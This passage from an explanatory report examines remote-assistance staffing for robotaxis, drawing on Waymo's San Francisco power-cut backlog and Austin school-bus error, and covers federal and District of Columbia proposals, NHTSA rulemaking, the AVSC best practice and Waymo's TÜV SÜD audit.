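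That many people would probably have prevented much of the backlog in San Francisco. The 829 cars that entered the affected area would have had about 276 assistants, nearly four times the number Waymo had on duty worldwide in February. But on an ordinary day most of those assistants would have had almost nothing to do. The ratio also stays the same when software improves and cars need less help, so companies have one less reason to improve the software. A limit on how long cars may wait, tested in a simulated power cut, would address the problem more directly.

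### Federal rules and bills

The United States had no federal standard for remote assistance when the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its report in March 2026, though companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA. Zoox has further obligations under a federal exemption, which expressly lets it use remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. The exemption shows that NHTSA can impose conditions on remote staff, but it applies only to Zoox.

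Markey (2026) asked NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, for federal oversight of remote staff. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Markey also said he was working on legislation to impose "strict guardrails" on companies' use of them.

He had already introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would make NHTSA require companies to report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Representative Kevin Mullin had introduced it in the House in July 2025. The bill would give every city figures like those that Waymo released only after San Francisco's power cut. These figures would not reveal the Austin mistake, because the car injured no one and made no unplanned stop.

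NHTSA is focusing on how the cars behave. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Morrison said the agency aimed to finish new safety requirements before President Trump's term ends. The agency plans to identify the "behavioral competencies" an automated vehicle needs and tests to measure them. It is also removing requirements written for human drivers, and in June it proposed dropping the requirement that driverless vehicles have a manual brake pedal. *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported in October that the Transportation Department was working to update its rules for trucks as well.

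A test in which a car has to stop for a school bus could address the Austin failure, but NHTSA would have to decide whether the car may request help during the test. Without help, the test would measure only the software, and a car could pass but still follow a remote assistant's wrong answer on the road. If help is allowed, a company could assign its best assistant to the test. A better test would deliberately give the car a wrong answer and check whether it stays stopped.

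### The bill in Washington, D.C.

The District of Columbia came closer than any of these federal proposals to regulating remote workers' conditions. According to Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, Councilmember Charles Allen's revised bill of 9 November 2026 would have let the city's for-hire vehicle department limit remote operators' hours, set the ratio of operators to cars and require operators to hold a driving licence. The bill would also have capped each company's fleet at 200 vehicles.

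Letting a department set the ratio is more flexible than fixing it in law, because officials could relax it as the cars improved. Officials would need to know how often cars request help and how long the cars wait for it, but companies have been unwilling to publish those figures. A limit on hours could have affected companies with 12-hour shifts, such as Aurora.

The bill was clearer than most about liability. It made the operating company the legal driver and barred it from forcing customers into arbitration. It presumed that the automated vehicle was in control if its automated driving system had been active in the 30 seconds before a crash. In Tempe, Uber's safety driver took over 0.02 seconds before impact. Under a rule like this, a company could not use a takeover that late to argue that its software wasn't driving.

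The bill stalled within a week. Collins reported on 16 November that council members and activists were divided over job losses and public safety (*Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*, 2026). Rogers thought paid rides were unlikely to begin before 2028 even if the council had passed the bill in 2026.

### The industry's standard and Waymo's audit

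Without federal rules, companies rely heavily on the AVSC's 2023 best practice for remote assistance. It defines the role and gives guidance on training and responding to a car's request, among other things. Interiano wrote that Aurora, a member of the consortium, "led the charge" to create the definitions, and that Aurora's operation conforms to them. Companies' involvement is useful because they know the services they run well, but it also means they helped write the standard by which they are judged.

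In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme against this document. The auditors visited a centre, checked for remote driving and examined how Waymo trains its staff. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, they also examined its cybersecurity. An audit like this could expose a company that let untrained people answer requests or secretly had staff drive its cars remotely.

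An audit could show whether a company follows the best practice, but it could not settle whether remote assistance is a safety function. The best practice assumes that it isn't, and Koopman disputes that assumption.

Within about two months of the announcement, Waymo's staff fell behind during the San Francisco power cut and an agent gave the wrong answer in Austin. Neither event proves that the auditors made a mistake, since a company can train its staff properly and still have too few of them when demand surges, and a trained person can misread a picture. But Waymo's post gives no error rates, waiting times or results from a simulated surge, which would have been the most useful figures for judging the risk of these failures. The post's claim that the audit "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence" goes well beyond the checks it describes.

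TÜV SÜD also audited how Waymo manages its safety case, using another AVSC best practice and an international standard, ISO 15026-2. It reviewed policies and interviewed staff to see whether the company applied them consistently. Such a review can find unsupported claims or outdated documents. It is weaker evidence that the cars are safe, because a company can follow a sound process and still rely on a mistaken assumption, for example that a small team can confirm every dark traffic light.

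Regulators could make better use of audits. The *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from the American consumer group Center for Auto Safety, suggests that before approving a company's service, regulators ask whether it has passed a safety case audit by qualified independent auditors. California does not require such an audit, but its DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case. Experts working for the regulator could ask for a random sample of past requests, judge the recordings without seeing the agents' answers, and count how often the agents were wrong.
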